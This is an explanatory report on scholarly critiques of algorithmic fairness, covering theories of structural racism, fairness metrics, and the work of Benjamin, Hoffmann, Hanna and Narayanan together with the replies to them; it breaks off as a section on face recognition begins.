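# Race, technology and the limits of fixing bias: the argument that fairness work treats symptoms and leaves racist institutions in place

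## Background: two ideas of racism and how computer scientists measure fairness

Police departments, courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and banks use computer programs to help decide whom to watch, detain, investigate, treat or lend to. Some of these programs produce worse results for Black people than for white people, and researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field of computer science, try to measure and close these gaps. Scholars of race and technology have argued, mostly since the mid-2010s, that closing the gap in a program's outputs can leave most of the harm in place, because the harm comes from the institution that uses the program and from the society around it. Much of this disagreement stems from an older disagreement about what racism is.

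### Prejudice and institutions

In everyday speech, racism usually means prejudice: a person believes that another race is inferior and treats its members badly. Social scientists long worked with much the same idea. In the standard account, as the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva (1997) summarised it in *Rethinking Racism*, racist beliefs produce prejudiced attitudes, which lead some people to discriminate. On that account, an organisation cannot be racist, and researchers would measure a country's racism by surveying its residents' opinions.

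Institutional or structural racism is a different idea, which starts from results. It means racial disadvantage that the ordinary working of laws, organisations and markets produces, whether or not anyone in them is prejudiced. For example, if a mostly white firm fills its vacancies by asking staff to recommend people they know, it can shut out Black applicants even if nobody there dislikes them, because the staff's friends and relatives are mostly white too. The sociologist Ted Mouw found in 2002 that, in predominantly white firms, hiring through referrals cut the probability of a Black hire by nearly 75% compared with newspaper advertisements. His study was observational, though it controlled for segregation by area and occupation, and for city and firm size. The computer scientists Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan cite the result in *A broader view of discrimination*, a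 chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

The term "institutional racism" comes from the activist Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. Their book *Black Power* (Ture and Hamilton, 1967) compares two sets of deaths in Birmingham, Alabama. White terrorists had bombed a Black church there and killed children, and most of the country deplored it. According to the book, five hundred Black babies also died in the city each year because they lacked proper food, shelter and medical care. Those deaths drew far less condemnation because they resulted from the operation of respected institutions, and nobody could point to the person who had caused them. Ture and Hamilton held that institutional racism still depends on anti-Black attitudes throughout society, including among respectable people who would never stone a Black family's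 house but who support the officials who keep things as they are.

Bonilla-Silva thought the institutional approach was still too loose. It had shown that white advantages were systematic, but it defined racism as prejudice plus power and gave researchers no rigorous way to study how a racially stratified society operates. Bonilla-Silva proposed the "racialized social system", a society that sorts people into races and distributes economic, political and social rewards partly by race, and used the word racism only for the ideology that justifies this arrangement. The defining feature of such a system is that races have different life chances. This difference can persist even when the system's methods change, as they did in the United States from slavery to the covert practices of the period after civil rights. In *Rethinking racism again*, Bonilla-Silva (2026) argues that the structure persists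 mainly because of habit and what ordinary people do and fail to do, and less because of highly racist people.

A drawback of defining the system by life chances is that a gap between races doesn't show which practice is sorting people or how much any one institution contributes. Statistical studies usually compare Black and white people who are alike in class, schooling and so on, and treat any remaining gap as discrimination. Bonilla-Silva accepts this method as useful but partial, because it skips the question of why one race is over-represented among the poor or the badly schooled to begin with. If a researcher finds that a bank treats Black and white applicants with equal savings equally, that rules out one kind of discrimination by the bank, but it doesn't explain why the Black applicants have smaller savings on average.

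### Harm without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the structural idea its most general form. Oppression traditionally means tyranny by a ruler or ruling group. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (1990, reprinted 2014), Young followed the social movements of the 1960s and 1970s in also using the word for disadvantages that arise from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society, through its unquestioned norms and the combined effect of everyone following the rules. Young accepted that individuals also assault and harass people, and that some groups gain from the oppression of others, but argued that most of the people who sustain oppression do so simply by doing their jobs.

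Young divided oppression into five forms. Exploitation is the steady transfer of the fruits of one group's labour to another. Young suggested that its specifically racial form is menial service work, which American employers long reserved for Black and Latino workers. Marginalization happens to people employers have no use for. They suffer poverty, and if they turn to the state for help, they also become subject to officials whose authority is often arbitrary and invasive. Powerlessness is the lack of any say over one's work and its conditions. Under cultural imperialism, people treat a dominant group's experience as the norm and see everyone else as a stereotype. Violence counts as oppression when members of a group have to live in fear of attack because of who they are. Young argued that distributing goods more evenly does not cure exploitation, because the transfer continues and re-creates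 the unequal distribution.

In a lecture, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), Young described how such harm can occur without a wrongdoer. Sandy, a white single mother of two, has to leave her flat because a developer is turning the building into condominiums. Rents near her job are too high, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out, finds a small flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, and then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She cannot pay it and faces homelessness. The letting agent went out of his way to help, and the landlord's deposit policy was typical. Young still called the result an injustice, because its causes are social and predictable. She contrasted this with the "liability model", which assigns responsibility to the agent whose action caused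 the harm. Sandy is white, so her case shows that structural injustice need not be racial. It becomes structural racism where race helps determine who ends up in her position. The philosopher Valentin Beck, in *Two forms of responsibility* (2020), accepts Young's diagnosis but rejects several of the assumptions behind her separation of the two kinds of responsibility.

### Perpetrators and victims in the law

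American courts had to choose between these ideas in practice. The legal scholar Alan David Freeman described their choice in *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law*, a 1978 article in the *Minnesota Law Review* that distinguished two perspectives on discrimination. From the victim's perspective, discrimination is a set of conditions: lack of jobs, money and housing, and the experience of always being seen as a member of a group. It ends when those conditions end. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is a series of actions that particular people inflict on others, and the law needs only to stop those actions.

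*Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation, can be read under either idea of racism. If the wrong was that Black children had separate and worse schools, the remedy is good, integrated schools. If the wrong was the state's practice of assigning pupils by race, the remedy is complete once the state stops, even if the same children still attend the same schools. Freeman noted that Black children in the 1970s had no right to an integrated education or to equal school resources, whereas under legal segregation they could at least have sued for equal resources.

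Freeman traced the perpetrator's perspective to two requirements, fault and causation. Under the fault requirement, the law condemned only intentional discrimination, so an employer or school board could escape liability by showing that it had a good reason for its action, or no reason at all. Everyone who had not intended harm then counted as innocent and resented being asked to bear any of the burden of repair. The causation requirement meant that victims had to isolate the conditions a particular wrongdoer had produced, even where removing those conditions alone would have made no difference to their lives. But for some years judges ordered remedies well beyond the violations they had found, and the Supreme Court upheld some uses of race to repair past harm, though Freeman thought the perpetrator's perspective was becoming dominant again by the time he wrote.

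Crenshaw, Thomas and colleagues (1995) placed the article among the "intellectual precursors" in their reader on critical race theory. This body of legal and social thought, which began in US law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, studies how law and institutions sustain racial hierarchy. The critique of algorithmic fairness also draws directly on the article. In *Where fairness fails*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann (2019) extended its analysis of fault and causation from courts to computer systems. Kinjal Dave, then a research analyst at the institute Data & Society, traced computing's use of the word "bias" back through social psychology to Walter Lippmann's 1922 writing on stereotypes. She objected that the word is used as if an algorithm were a flawed individual, when schools, businesses and governments use algorithms to carry out policy.

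### How a predictive algorithm works, and how bias gets in

A predictive algorithm learns from past cases. A developer collects records of people whose outcomes are already known, such as defendants released before trial. The records include facts about each person (age, charge, earlier arrests) and whether police arrested them again. A program searches for the combination of facts that best matches those outcomes. The resulting model gives each new defendant a score, say 0.7 for an estimated 70% chance of rearrest, and a judge or a fixed rule turns the score into a decision. The score describes a group, so a 0.7 is accurate if police rearrest seven of every ten people who receive it, even though they don't rearrest the other three.

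In *Algorithmic Bias*, Birhane (2026) notes that problems can arise at every stage, from framing the task to using the finished system. Three ways they arise matter most for the rest of this report.

The data may be skewed. Police make more arrests in districts they patrol more heavily, and a model that learns from arrest records will rate the residents of those districts as riskier. Small samples can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its program gives a lower score to the next Jamila who applies.

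The developer may choose a poor target for the model to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the available databases record arrests. If two people commit the same offence and the police are watching only one of them, the model may be trained on data in which only that person offended. Collecting more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

Proxies are pieces of information that stand in for race. COMPAS, a commercial score that many American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not take race as an input, but in a segregated country a person's address or school carries much of the same information. Proxies can lead to unequal treatment even when nobody intends it. The retailer Staples offered lower online prices in postal districts where a competitor had a shop. This was an ordinary business decision, but those districts were wealthier on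 average.

### Three measures of fairness

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. Researchers have proposed at least eleven. Three cover most of the ground, and a court's risk score can illustrate them all:

- Demographic parity means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, so that if the tool recommends release for 70 of every 100 white defendants, it does so for 70 of every 100 Black defendants.
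- Equal error rates means that false positives and false negatives are equally common in each group, so that the tool wrongly labels as high risk 20 of every 100 defendants who are not rearrested, and wrongly labels as low risk 30 of every 100 who are, whether they are Black or white.
- Calibration means that the same score carries the same observed probability of the outcome in every group, so that if police rearrest 40 of every 100 white defendants who score 7 out of 10, they rearrest 40 of every 100 Black defendants who score 7.

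To check for equal error rates, an analyst takes everyone with the same outcome and looks at what the tool had predicted. To check calibration, the analyst takes everyone with the same score and looks at what happened to them. An imperfect tool cannot satisfy both when groups have different base rates, meaning that the recorded outcome is more common in one group than another. Both checks also rely on recorded outcomes being accurate, whereas demographic parity does not use outcomes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still exaggerate how often Black defendants offend.

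All of these calculations require data on each person's race, which can be hard to determine. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, looked into the field's best-known dataset, the COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and learned that the journalists who had obtained it did not know how the county decided anyone's race. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that in Wisconsin, one person's race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. Hanna and colleagues criticize the field for treating race as a fixed personal attribute, like height, and so losing sight of the institutions that give the category its consequences, but they do not want researchers to stop measuring it.

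### Where correction can act

Bias mitigation means changing a system's data, model or outputs to shrink measured differences between groups. A developer can gather more records from an underrepresented group or give some records more weight. During training, the developer can add a penalty for gaps between groups, and the size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the developer trades for a smaller gap. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group so that error rates match. Adjusting outputs this way requires no access to the model's inner workings, but it treats people differently by race, which American law often forbids.

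Outcomes can be unequal even when there is little in the algorithm to correct. A 2018 study by current and former Uber employees found that women driving for the company earned 7% less per active hour than men, although the program that assigned trips took no account of a driver's sex. Differences in where people drove, how long they had driven for Uber and how fast they drove explained the whole gap, and the researchers concluded that discrimination had played no part. In *A broader view of discrimination*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say they think all three factors could plausibly count as discrimination. For instance, women may leave sooner because passengers harass them, which the study did not examine. The three suggest remedies such as easier reporting of harassment, warnings to drivers who speed and safer neighbourhoods, and they hold that technical fixes are only a small fraction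 of the useful interventions against discrimination.

### Writing on race and technology up to 2019

Worry about computers and unfair treatment is older than machine learning. Hoffmann dates it to the 1950s and 1960s, when the US government began to computerise its records and Congress held hearings on credit agencies' files. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an influential general account of bias in computer systems, which covered little of the history of any particular group. Bernard Harcourt's 2006 work dealt directly with racial profiling and statistical prediction in policing.

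Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) starts its history of surveillance with slavery, whereas such histories usually start with the modern prison or the computer. Browne, a scholar of Black studies, began with the slave ship and the branding of captives, which she read as an early form of biometric identification. In the eighteenth century, New York City's lantern laws required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them, so that anyone could see and stop them. In 1783 British officers compiled the *Book of Negroes*, a ledger with physical descriptions of some 3,000 Black people leaving New York by ship, and being listed in it helped determine whether a person could leave. Browne followed these practices through to present-day airport searches. Because being easy to identify put enslaved people in danger, her history gives a reason to doubt that better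 recognition always benefits the person recognised.

Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examined how search engines represent Black women and girls. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) studied automated decisions about welfare, housing for homeless people and child protection in three parts of the United States. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) examined new technologies that look neutral, or even progressive, but reproduce racial hierarchy.

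## The argument in four claims, and the main replies

The critics' argument usually starts with institutions that treated Black people worse long before they used computers. When a developer trains a program on such an institution's records, or builds it to serve the institution's existing purposes, the program continues that treatment. Researchers then find and correct a gap between racial groups in the program's outputs, but the police department or welfare office carries on as before and can now describe its tool as fair.

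Critics differ over how much good correcting a biased system does. Ruha Benjamin, in a talk published as Data & Society's *Race After Technology*, said that fixing a biased health-care program was fine in itself but would not repair the insurance system or the racism in medical training. She worried that the technical fix would satisfy people so much that they would lose sight of the larger problems.

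Critics tend to make the argument's claims together, but some could be true while others are false. The division into four claims below is this report's own.

### Four claims and how to test them

The scope claim is that fairness metrics measure how an institution distributes its decisions but cannot show whether it should be making them. A court could detain Black and white defendants at the same rate and still be detaining people it has no right to hold. Because the claim is largely about what a statistic can express, the best evidence for it is a system that passes the usual fairness tests but that people still have good reason to oppose. The claim would matter much less if bias audits regularly led institutions to reconsider whether they should be making these decisions.

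According to the cause claim, racial gaps arise mainly outside the algorithm, so correcting the algorithm leaves most of the harm in place. In principle, this is the easiest of the four claims to test. It gains support if a hospital corrects its program and the gap between Black and white patients' health barely changes, but it is wrong about that hospital if most of the gap closes. Researchers have to measure patients' health, not just the program's scores, because the correction is designed to shrink the gap in scores.

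The legitimation claim is that certifying a system as fair makes the institution that uses it look more legitimate and delays deeper reform. The first effect is fairly easy to document, since companies and agencies advertise their audits. Delay is much harder to show, because nobody can observe the reforms that would have happened without the certificate. A good study would compare similar agencies with and without certified tools and see which changed their practices sooner. Agencies that abandon a tool or change their policy after an audit are evidence against the claim.

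The inclusion claim is that making a system work better on an oppressed group can increase the power held over that group. One clear example proves that this can happen, so the useful question is when it does. A rise in stops, fines or arrests after a system became better at recognising people would support the claim. It would count against the claim if wrongful accusations fell instead, or if people gained a service they wanted.

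If only the scope and cause claims are true, correcting a program is not enough, but the only reason to refuse the correction would be that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. The case for opposing a correction outright depends on the legitimation or inclusion claim.

### From bad actors to bad data

Hoffmann, who applied Freeman's critique of the courts to computing, finds three habits of American antidiscrimination law in fairness research. One is the search for a culprit, which for courts was a bad actor and for engineers is bad data or a bad algorithm. Many engineers accept that discrimination can be unintentional, but Hoffmann thinks this changes little, because they still want a discrete source they can isolate and repair. They write of biases that "sneak in" to a system, as if from outside. They treat anything they cannot trace to a particular dataset or design choice as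 someone else's problem or an unfortunate fact of history. She sees the same habit in corporate training on unconscious bias, which treats prejudice like an infection that staff can clear up in a few seminars.

The second habit is to look at one kind of disadvantage at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men in race claims and with white women in sex claims. An employer that hired Black men for its factory and white women for its office could show that it hired both Black people and women, even if it had never hired a Black woman. A fairness test that checks race and sex separately can miss this kind of discrimination. Computer scientists have since developed methods that check very large numbers of subgroups. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but says combining attributes does not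 explain how institutions produce these categories and rank the people in them.

She also objects to equal error rates, because the same error harms some people more than others. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 10 of every 100 honest claimants in both a richer group and a poorer one. If 8 of the 10 richer claimants have the time and money to win an appeal, but only 3 of the 10 poorer ones do, then 2 in 100 richer claimants lose their benefits and 7 in 100 poorer claimants do, even though the error rates are equal. This is a good objection to measuring fairness when the program produces its score, but a weaker one to measurement in general, since an auditor could also count who kept their benefits after appeals.

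The third habit is to attend only to rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann follows Young and other critics of distributive theories of justice, and borrows an example from disability studies. A person in a wheelchair may have every right to enter a building and money to spend inside it, but neither is much use if the architect designed it with only stairs. Background arrangements like this determine what people can do with the goods they have. Some harms have little to do with goods. A company can refund money, but an apology and a small software change do not make up for an insult to someone's dignity.

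Hoffmann argues by analogy with the law and does not measure what happened to any system after it was corrected. She cites mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap as signs that the legal approach has failed the people at the bottom. Both show that antidiscrimination law has not been enough, but neither shows how much worse things would have been without it. Hoffmann also says that rights and resources may belong in future solutions, and that she is not offering a "fatal diagnosis".

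### Benjamin's New Jim Code

Benjamin calls the wider pattern the "New Jim Code". The name adapts the title of Michelle Alexander's book on mass imprisonment, *The New Jim Crow*, which itself alludes to the laws that segregated the American South until the 1960s. Benjamin defines the New Jim Code as new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people see as more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of the past. Hopkins quotes this definition in a review that shares the book's title, *Race After Technology*. Benjamin describes four forms of the New Jim Code, each in its own chapter.

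Engineered inequity "explicitly works to amplify social hierarchies", in a phrase Graeff quotes in *Race After Technology book review*. The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology* describes Benjamin's example, Beauty AI, a 2016 beauty contest judged by a machine-learning program. The program chose only six non-white winners from thousands of entrants. Its developers had trained it on photographs labelled for features such as wrinkles, facial symmetry and skin colour, and Benjamin argues that those labels already contained biased ideas of beauty. The example fits the word "explicitly" poorly, because the result confused the developers. Benjamin told an audience at Data & Society that she had first tried to leave intention out of her analysis, until a colleague pointed out that nobody can design anything without intending something. She now looks for other intentions, such as maximising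 profit, that can have discriminatory effects even when the designer means no harm.

Default discrimination occurs when designers ignore social divisions and so repeat them. *Discriminatory data*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, retells an example from 2013, when a Twitter user wrote that Google Maps had told her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. She took this as proof that no Black engineers worked on it. She may have been right, but one mistake by a text-reading program is weak evidence. Benjamin doesn't think hiring Black engineers would be enough. In a passage The Nation quotes, she says that a Black programmer, surrounded by the same racial meanings and commercial pressures as her colleagues, might also write software that perpetuates stereotypes, or might notice the problem and lack the power to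 change it.

Coded exposure concerns who is visible and to whom. Benjamin (2019) gives colour film as an example in *Coded Exposure*, the book's third chapter. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak supplied photographers with "Shirley cards", reference pictures of a white woman that they used to set the exposure, so darker faces came out underexposed. A photographer could add light for a Black child sitting alone, but this did not work when Black and white children sat together in a school photograph. Black parents complained, but the industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture also complained that their brown products looked flat in advertisements.

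Better film corrected an exclusion and plainly benefited the families. Benjamin then turns to apartheid South Africa, where the government required Black people to carry passbooks that restricted where they could go. Anyone caught in a city without one risked a fine, prison or removal. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which made it better at photographing Black people for the passbooks. A camera that worked well on dark skin therefore helped the state control the people it photographed. This example strongly supports the inclusion claim, and the comparison with school photographs suggests that the claim applies when the government wants the pictures, rather than the families.

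The Polaroid case also bears on the legitimation claim, but gives it less support. Black Polaroid employees in the United States, led by the photographer Ken Williams and the chemist Caroline Hunter, organised protests against these sales. Polaroid responded by trying to improve conditions for its Black workers in South Africa. The activists judged these reforms inadequate and kept up the pressure for seven years, until Polaroid left South Africa. The partial reform may have delayed Polaroid's departure, but it did not end the campaign.

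Technological benevolence covers products that their makers offer as remedies for social bias. Benjamin's example in the Data & Society talk is Promise, a start-up whose investors include the musician Jay-Z. Promise said it would keep people out of jail before trial, and it tracked them through an app and GPS monitoring. Benjamin argued that this tracking made it easier to lock people up again. She contrasted Promise with Appolition, an app that turns users' spare change into bail money. By the time of the talk, Appolition had raised more than $137,000 and helped to free at least 40 people. Courts return bail when a case ends, so the same money can be used to free someone else.

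Whether Promise expands control depends on what would have happened to its users without it. An ankle monitor or a tracking app is an improvement for someone who would have been in jail, but a new restriction for someone the judge would have released without conditions. Benjamin's talk gave no figures on how many people fell into each group, so the example is better evidence that Promise could expand control than that it has.

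Benjamin thinks reform can itself extend the reach of carceral institutions, meaning police, prisons and others that control people through surveillance and confinement. *A New Jim Code?* (Zong 2019), notes from another of her talks, records her saying that how change comes about matters, because a desire to do better can backfire. Her book is a work of synthesis, as Graeff says approvingly, though The Nation finds that its many secondary sources can make it read like a literature review. The book shows well how varied these cases are, but it does not estimate how often well-meant fixes make things worse, which a reader would need to know before deciding to oppose fixes in general.

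### Race as a relation, and bias as a diversion

Hanna and colleagues see race as a relation, something that institutions and other people do with a person's appearance, ancestry and status, rather than a fixed attribute. Some of their evidence comes from surveys, in which people may become more likely to report a lighter racial category after their incomes rise, and a darker one after they lose a job or go to prison. On this evidence, a prison record can affect a person's recorded race, whereas most fairness studies assume that race comes before the prison record.

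They also point out that "race" can mean how people identify themselves, which box they tick on a form, how strangers see them or how they think strangers see them. A researcher studying racial profiling needs to know what race the police officer thought the person was, but how people identify themselves is more useful for studying voting. Using the wrong measure can hide part of a disparity.

Hanna and colleagues object to group metrics mainly because these treat all groups as interchangeable. Demographic parity, for instance, registers the same violation whether a program favours white applicants or Black applicants by ten percentage points. They consider this an incomplete version of a race-conscious policy because it ignores the hierarchy between the groups. Many defenders of equal treatment would call the symmetry a virtue. The disagreement is about what equality requires, so statistics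 cannot settle it.

As an alternative, Hanna and colleagues recommend studying the effects of racism rather than the effects of race, as some public health researchers already do. If a researcher names race as the cause of an illness, readers may look for an explanation in the bodies of Black patients, whereas if the researcher names racism, they look at housing, pollution and clinics. For an example closer to computing, Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team could see that something was wrong without comparing the systems' outputs by race.

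In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) adds that sociologists have long had more specific terms and theories for what computer scientists call societal bias. He argues that society continually reproduces inequality. If he is right, cleaning the data once will not be enough, because new data will come from the same society.

Hanna and colleagues also quote J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who wants researchers to reject putting human beings in cages, not just argue about how an algorithm defines protected groups. This is the most radical form of the scope claim, and it leads to abolition, the programme of shrinking and replacing carceral institutions instead of improving them.

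The legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a related complaint in their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. Nissenbaum had co-written the influential 1996 account of bias in computer systems, so she was criticising a field she had helped to start. They argue that computer scientists have turned a social problem into a computational puzzle, which hides its causes, and that solving the puzzle can make things worse, for example by perfecting a surveillance tool. The worst effect, in their view, is that debate about bias crowds out the question of whether anyone should build a given system at all, and who gets to decide. Calling this a diversion assumes that attention is limited, so that time spent on bias is taken from the larger question. That may be true of a research laboratory's budget, but it is less obviously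 true of public debate, where one scandal can lead people to ask about others.

### A computer scientist's version

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the fairness textbook with Barocas and Hardt, has reached a similar verdict without relying on critical race theory. He calls writing it a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the fairness movement has been only minimally effective at preventing harm from automated decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS score's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no gap. People could still ask whether the state may jail someone for a crime it merely expects, and whether defendants can challenge a score they do not understand.

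Narayanan's main example is hiring. Employers use automated tools to screen applicants, and vendors advertise that these tools have passed bias audits. As far as he knows, no vendor has ever allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether the tool predicts how well someone will do the job. Some tools score recorded video interviews, in which applicants answer fixed questions with no interviewer present. Others have applicants play games, such as pumping up a virtual balloon and deciding when to stop. Journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested one video tool, Retorio, and found that the score rose sharply when they edited a bookshelf into the background or added glasses to the applicant's face.

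A hiring tool that scored people at random could pass a bias audit, since random scores favour no group. Narayanan thinks it would still do harm, because it makes people perform for a machine and ties their prospects to guessing what will score well. Employers use these tools mostly for jobs such as shop and call-centre work, and rarely to hire psychologists or software engineers, so lower-paid people bear most of the harm. Standard fairness metrics miss this unfairness because they assess one system at a time, not who is subjected to it. Narayanan suspects that many employers don't much care whether the tools work, since ordinary interviews are not very effective either, and the software is cheap and provides a legal defence. He calls the fairness audit a "bandage for a bandage", because the software already covers up a broken hiring process.

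The hiring example is among the clearest evidence for the scope claim, since the industry addressed bias in its products while avoiding the more basic question of whether they worked. It also supports half of the legitimation claim, because vendors got good publicity from their audits and escaped scrutiny on that basic question. Narayanan is more careful than many critics about the other half, that small improvements block larger ones. He notes that scholars often assert or imply this and says that it is "hard to test empirically". He leaves open whether the push for fairness in such fields makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it.

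He also lists a few cases in which pressure over bias led to change. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding that it was biased against women. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool that seemed to flag too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. The Amazon case is a problem for a strict version of the scope claim, because a finding of bias led the company to give up the tool.

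For the many other cases, Narayanan sees three kinds of underlying problem. Sometimes the disparity is a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement. Sometimes people have no way to get an explanation or appeal. His example is a Dutch system that falsely accused people of welfare fraud, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. And sometimes the dispute is about political values. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose where to offer free same-day delivery, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. A fairness metric can measure this gap but can't determine how much of it a retailer has a duty to close.

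Unlike many of the critics, Narayanan thinks that such questions belong to democratic politics. In his view, fairness researchers tried to achieve redistribution by presenting it as a technical correction or as the enforcement of existing law. The attempt met resistance because redistribution is unpopular with much of the American public. He wants researchers to put more work into changing public opinion. Some of his former colleagues answer that this takes too long for people who have already waited for generations. He also does not resolve the risk that leaving the matter to public opinion would give Black Americans less protection than they have now, since one purpose of antidiscrimination law is to protect minorities from what majorities prefer.

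His other departure is to ask how governments and companies should design what he calls "algorithmic bureaucracies". A bureaucracy sets goals, turns them into policies and applies the policies to individuals. In a traditional agency the goals often stay vague, and officials work them out while choosing between policies. A predictive program needs an explicit goal from the start, and if nobody in authority supplies one, a programmer may pick whatever is convenient. Narayanan therefore wants procedures for setting goals in public. He also wants researchers to compare the program with simpler uses of the same money. For example, a welfare agency could spend less on predicting who is neediest and use the savings to help more people. The economist and computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that under certain conditions this does more good. Narayanan says that critics who ask only which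 systems should exist are raising a vital but somewhat blunt question. An abolitionist could reply that people would still be jailed under better procedures for deciding whom to jail.

### Compared with whom?

Defenders of algorithms often begin by comparing them with the people they would replace. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that human decisions are harder to inspect than algorithmic ones. A manager who rejects a Black applicant may hide the reason or not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data, see which outcome the developer chose to predict, and run the program again with one fact changed. This works only if the law makes organisations keep these records and hand them over, and the four authors called for such rules.

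Some evidence suggests that the gains could be large. In another 2018 study, Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues simulated replacing judges' decisions about pretrial detention with an algorithm's predictions. Narayanan reports that in the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results are simulated, and real judges can ignore a score.

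This reply is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove an algorithm without replacing it with something better. It also limits the cause claim, because if biased officials produce part of a racial gap, a better decision rule can remove that part, even though the algorithm did not create it. The scope claim survives because the comparison covers only who should make the decision, not whether anyone should. The reply may even strengthen the legitimation claim, since proof that a program outperforms judges could make detention look more acceptable. It does not refute the inclusion claim, because a program can be more accurate than a judge and still give the state more power over the people it scores.

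The legal scholar Sandra Mayson replied differently in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), arguing that the problem lies in prediction itself. Any prediction uses the past to judge the future, so in a racially unequal society it will carry past inequality forward. Skewed arrest records will distort a judge's predictions much as they distort a program's. Going back to human judgment would therefore repeat the inequality in a form that is harder to see. Mayson also doubted that removing race from the inputs, or adjusting the scores to make them equal, would solve the problem.

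Mayson agrees with the cause claim and uses it against critics who single out algorithms. This does little to weaken Benjamin's or Hoffmann's argument, since both already blame the surrounding society. It has a more interesting implication for scope, because Mayson suggested that courts could respond to high risk with support instead of detention. A court might then offer a lift to someone predicted to miss a court date, and the same unequal scores would direct more help to Black defendants instead of more punishment. On this view the important choice is what the institution does with the prediction, which fairness metrics don't usually cover. This also qualifies the inclusion claim, because being easier to predict is less dangerous when the response is help that a person can refuse.

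### What measurement and partial repairs can do

Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and colleagues replied to the worry about diversion in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They accepted much of the criticism of technical fixes and asked what computing could still contribute to reform. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it and force officials to state goals they would rather leave vague. Computer scientists can show that a technical solution will not do what its sellers promise. Computing also "can foreground long-standing social problems in a new way", in a line Narayanan quotes.

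Narayanan's account of the movement's history supports that last point. A centralised program is much easier to test for bias than thousands of separate human decisions, and civil rights groups used such tests to draw new attention to long-standing inequalities. In the mid-to-late 2010s, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe view to near consensus.

This is the most direct challenge to the legitimation claim, because it describes the opposite effect. Measuring bias does sometimes embarrass an institution and sometimes protect it, probably depending partly on who controls the measurement. ProPublica chose its own question about COMPAS and published an answer that the vendor disputed. Hiring vendors chose to have their products audited for bias but not for validity.

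The scope claim is true of fairness metrics, but it would be false if critics extended it to quantitative research in general. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, so detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. According to the study, which Narayanan discusses, no existing risk tool can identify such people. Other researchers could contest the method, since people may be poor at imagining either experience. But Stevenson and Mayson used numbers to ask whether courts should detain people on the basis of a risk score at all.

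The last reply is that relieving symptoms has value. Someone wrongly labeled dangerous by a program may spend weeks in jail and lose a job, and later court reform will not undo that harm. Most of the critics accept this. Benjamin told her audience at Data & Society that she was making a "both/and suggestion", in which people correct the technology and also keep working on the structures behind it. The reply does not contradict the scope and cause claims, because nobody who makes it says that biased technology is the whole problem.

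It does challenge the legitimation claim. To reject a correction that would help people now, a critic needs reason to think that it would do more harm by delaying deeper reform than it would prevent. Neither Hoffmann nor Benjamin estimates this, and Narayanan doubts that anyone easily could. The inclusion claim holds up better because it questions whether the correction helps at all, as with clearer passbook photographs, which brought no relief to Black South Africans in the 1970s.

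## Face recognition: better accuracy in the hands of the police

Face recognition software is a close modern counterpart to Polaroid's passbook camera. Early commercial programs made many more mistakes on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones, and researchers pressed the companies to fix this. Police departments were already using the technology, so a program that worked better on Black faces would also help police find Black people. Whether this harms them depends on how a police search works, what kinds of mistakes it makes and whose photographs it covers.

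### From a photograph to a suspect

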